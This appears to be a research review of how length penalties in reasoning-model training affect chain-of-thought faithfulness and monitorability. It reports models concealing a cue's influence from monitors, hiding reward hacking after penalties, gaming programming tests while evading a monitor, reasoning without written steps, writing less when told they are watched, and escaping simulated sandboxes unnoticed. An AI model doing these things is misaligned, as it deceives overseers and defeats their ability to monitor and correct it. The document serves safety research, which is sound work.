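For the original Qwen3-8B, the predictors were right 68.3% of the time without the reasoning and 77.8% with it. The reasoning removed 9.5 of the 31.7 points of error, a faithfulness of about 30%. These figures are averages over three predictors and seven sets of questions. Six sets involve predictions about a person, such as whether an employee will leave, and the seventh is about which group a self-driving car should spare.

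| Model | Original | ThinkPrune | Group-relative | L1, 512 | L1, 1,000 | L1, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Eight of those 11 involve L1, which accounts for three settings per model, so the tally reflects L1 more than brevity in general. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo's by 29% with no loss of faithfulness. The group-relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and its faithfulness rose.

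The three L1 columns also test the effect of the budget itself, because each row shows one trained model with three different token targets. Raising the target from 512 to 3,000 tokens improved faithfulness by two points on Qwen3-4B and lowered it on the other two models. The larger budget therefore did not undo the loss of faithfulness that came with training.

### Answers that no explanation could predict

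Most of the loss in prediction accuracy came from models answering the same question inconsistently, rather than from reasons they left out. If a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time, a predictor can't be right more than 60% of the time, however complete the reasoning is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this limit by asking each model every question ten times.

The diabetes questions show the effect most clearly. The original Olmo model relied on glucose, answering yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk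 factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed that reasoning. Faithfulness on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

The researchers also estimated how much of each loss in faithfulness came from the lower ceiling. With the group-relative reward, Qwen3-4B's ceiling fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. If its reasoning had stayed as informative relative to that ceiling, faithfulness would have dropped from 32.7% to about 25%. It dropped to 23.0%, so the lower ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the loss. It explained more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell.

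Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). All three L1 models were least consistent at their longest target, so short reasoning doesn't seem to have made the answers erratic. Training sometimes helped. On a set of questions about bank customers, L1 made Qwen3-4B's answers more consistent and raised its faithfulness by around 20 points.

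"Loss of faithfulness" is a slightly odd name for this, because a model that answers erratically isn't hiding anything. But a doctor who read that glucose decided one case would often be wrong to expect it to decide the next.

The reasoning itself did get worse in one kind of case, where a small change to the question changed the model's answer. Even the original models explained these cases badly. For example, the original Olmo model answered no for a woman with a low genetic risk of diabetes and yes for an otherwise identical woman with a medium risk. Its reasoning about the first woman had dismissed genetic risk and relied on glucose, so all three predictors wrongly expected a no for the second woman after reading it. Without the reasoning, all three predicted yes. On cases like this, reading the original models' reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and training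 for brevity lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Influences that a monitor can still see

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted an influence in the question, had a monitor read only the chain of thought, and scored monitorability from 0 to 1, much as Guan and colleagues do. In one test, the influence was a user's political or personal views. In the other, it was a sentence added to a medical exam question, such as one saying that most colleagues believe A is correct when A is wrong.

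With the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. In the shortest chains, the models still began by summarising the user's profile and then related the answer to it.

The influence of the medical cues was easier to hide. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with L1's 512-token target all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen3-4B's score fell little with a 3,000-token target, so the budget did matter here. The tight target hid an influence that the monitor could have detected with a looser one.

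But a minimum number of tokens would not guarantee visibility. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, yet Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The loss depended more on how much the chains had shrunk relative to the original model's average than on their length. This may be because some models need more words to express the same reasoning.

The cue's influence disappeared from the written reasoning in two ways. In one case, the right treatment was dantrolene and the cue said that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and gave the cue as its reason. With L1's shortest target, it chose the same drug but argued for it on clinical grounds. The share of its cue-following answers in which the reasoning seemed to ignore the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented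 it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached by itself, which gives a monitor little reason for suspicion. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

Some models also became easier to sway. On Qwen3-4B, the cue about colleagues raised the chance of the wrong answer by 21 percentage points before training and by 31 points after training with the 512-token target. After that training, the model's reasoning showed the cue's influence less often. Training did not make the models defer more to a user's views.

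All of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answering single questions. The researchers considered testing agents with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete those tasks reliably enough.

### Why another study found harm

*Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor and, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning beyond a fixed length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also review *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which found no consistent effect from a penalty on the number of words. The models in that study did learn to avoid the penalty without thinking less, as Graves's networks had. They reasoned in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so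 a simple word counter may count a whole sentence as one word.

The conflicting results make sense if the harm depends on how many tokens the monitor needs to see. Suppose a response is already over its L1 target. Admitting that the user's view influenced the answer might take 20 tokens and lower the reward by 0.006, while keeping 1,500 tokens of intermediate steps for the monitor to follow would lower it by 0.45. Training would then push strongly toward removing the steps and only very weakly toward removing the admission. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested influences that a model can disclose in a sentence. This account predicts both results if the toy tasks instead required a monitor to follow the steps.

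The penalty's strength also matters, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found clear harm under their tightest target. Neither earlier study compared several kinds of length penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether a gentler one would have been safe.

### Penalizing what the reasoning contains

A length penalty applies equally to every token, whereas a penalty on content targets particular statements and can teach a model to hide them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues in which penalizing reasoning about reward hacking led models to conceal their intent and continue hacking.

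Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a test with a shortcut, but loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. It can avoid the penalty by doing the work properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. The second is easier to learn, because it always earns 1, while doing the work properly takes more effort and may fail.

A length penalty applies to all text, but it can have a similar effect to a penalty on disclosures when the target length is too short to fit both the model's argument and its disclosures, as with the medical cues.

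### Training the missing information back in

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. The model writes several chains and answers for each question. The reward for each pair is

[log P(answer | question, its own chain) − log (average P(answer | question, chain) over all the chains)] / tokens in the answer

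Suppose a model writes four chains of thought and ends the first with the one-token answer A. A has a probability of 80% after that chain and 20% after each of the other three, so the average is 35% and the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or 0.83. If A were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be 0, because reading the chain would not help an observer predict the answer.

This reward is similar in form to De Sabbata's, but it uses the model's own answer, right or wrong, where De Sabbata's is based on whether the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer. This reward needs no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

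The method gives no extra reward for making an already informative chain more informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by developing a private code, in which an innocent phrase reliably precedes a certain answer but means nothing to a reader.

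The researchers first damaged gpt-oss-120b by training it for 200 steps with a length penalty. Another model gave its reasoning a combined score from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. The researchers then applied their method, using only questions from the first subject area in the table.

| Questions | Original score | After length penalty | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
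| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The model recovered part of the loss while keeping most of the reduction in length, so some of what the length penalty had removed takes few tokens to restore. But the loss was small. On the science questions, the score had fallen by 0.31 points and then recovered about 0.18. The ratings also measure how complete the reasoning looks, and reasoning can look complete while omitting a cue that decided the answer.

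In a harder experiment, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding its tricks from a monitor. They used held-out tests to check which solutions were real.

| Training | Gamed the tests | Really solved the task | Gamed responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repair without the private-code penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
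| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, the number of gamed responses that the monitor misses falls from about 850 to about 170 per 1,000 responses. Most of that improvement comes from the model gaming less often, and the monitor still misses more than 60% of the gaming that remains. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between a model revealing its strategy and replacing it with another. A developer would welcome either change, and the reward does not favour one over the other.

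Bakker and Anwar's summary of the work, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), adds that the training made outputs more consistent with the reasoning before them in all their settings. That addresses part of the problem with Lewis-Lim's diabetes answers. A model could still give different answers about the same patient if its reasoning changed between attempts, even if each answer followed from the reasoning before it.

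### Reasoning without written steps

Length penalties, monitors and repair stages act only on reasoning that the model writes down. The newest models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's November 2026 study linked this ability to lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token.

The link plausibly arises because much human text gives results without the working. To predict what follows "17 times 24 is", a network must compute 408 without writing intermediate steps, so training for better prediction also rewards calculation inside the forward pass. If this is right, models will have less need to write out their reasoning even if no developer penalizes length. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all the leading developers to publish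 how the two measures relate in their own models.

OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra's reported looped design would be an example, because passing the same text through the layers several times allows a longer chain of dependent operations per written token. OpenAI disputes that reporting, and Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that the company says Astra does not reason in a hidden layer. Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but OpenAI says this was unintentional.

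The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, earlier models could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take such a student about 40 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a more varied set of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra came out in September 2026, and it did especially well on serial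 reasoning tasks, which used to require written steps.

The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models do this without being told to. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

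Lewis-Lim's reassuring result may not extend to models that can reason without writing. The small models in that study had to write in order to reason, so a length penalty could only make their writing more compact. A model that can internally do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes could also satisfy the penalty by not writing the steps at all. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment on such a model.

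### What a token count still measures

Much of the research on compute budgets uses token counts to measure effort. This works best when comparing a model with itself. If each token takes about the same computation, a model that writes 6,000 tokens at high effort and 2,000 at low effort does roughly three times as much computing to generate the longer output. Even this comparison would fail for a looped model that varied its number of passes per token, just as Graves's networks could use one update or ten on a single item.

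Token counts are less reliable for comparing effort between models. If one model solves a problem in 4,000 tokens and another answers it in 50, the second may have found the problem easier, guessed, or done most of the work internally. This makes it hard to test the resource-rational prediction that effort should peak on problems of medium difficulty, because a stronger model starts writing out its reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve internally.

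Token counts can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. A researcher who saw only the token counts might conclude that the agents were trying less hard.

Researchers can partly correct for this by first measuring which problems a model solves with no written reasoning. The length of a chain of thought is a poor measure of how much thinking those problems required, but it remains informative on problems the model can solve only with written steps. The price of the tokens is still the right measure of cost, while the number of operations or the running time on fixed hardware is a better measure of computation.

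The same boundary matters for catching shortcuts. A good student would need far less than 40 minutes to think of returning 29 for the tested dates, so a strong model might settle on that shortcut without writing about it. The edit would still appear in the code and in the model's action log. But in the institute's tests, a monitor that saw only actions was far from reliable. The researchers instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.
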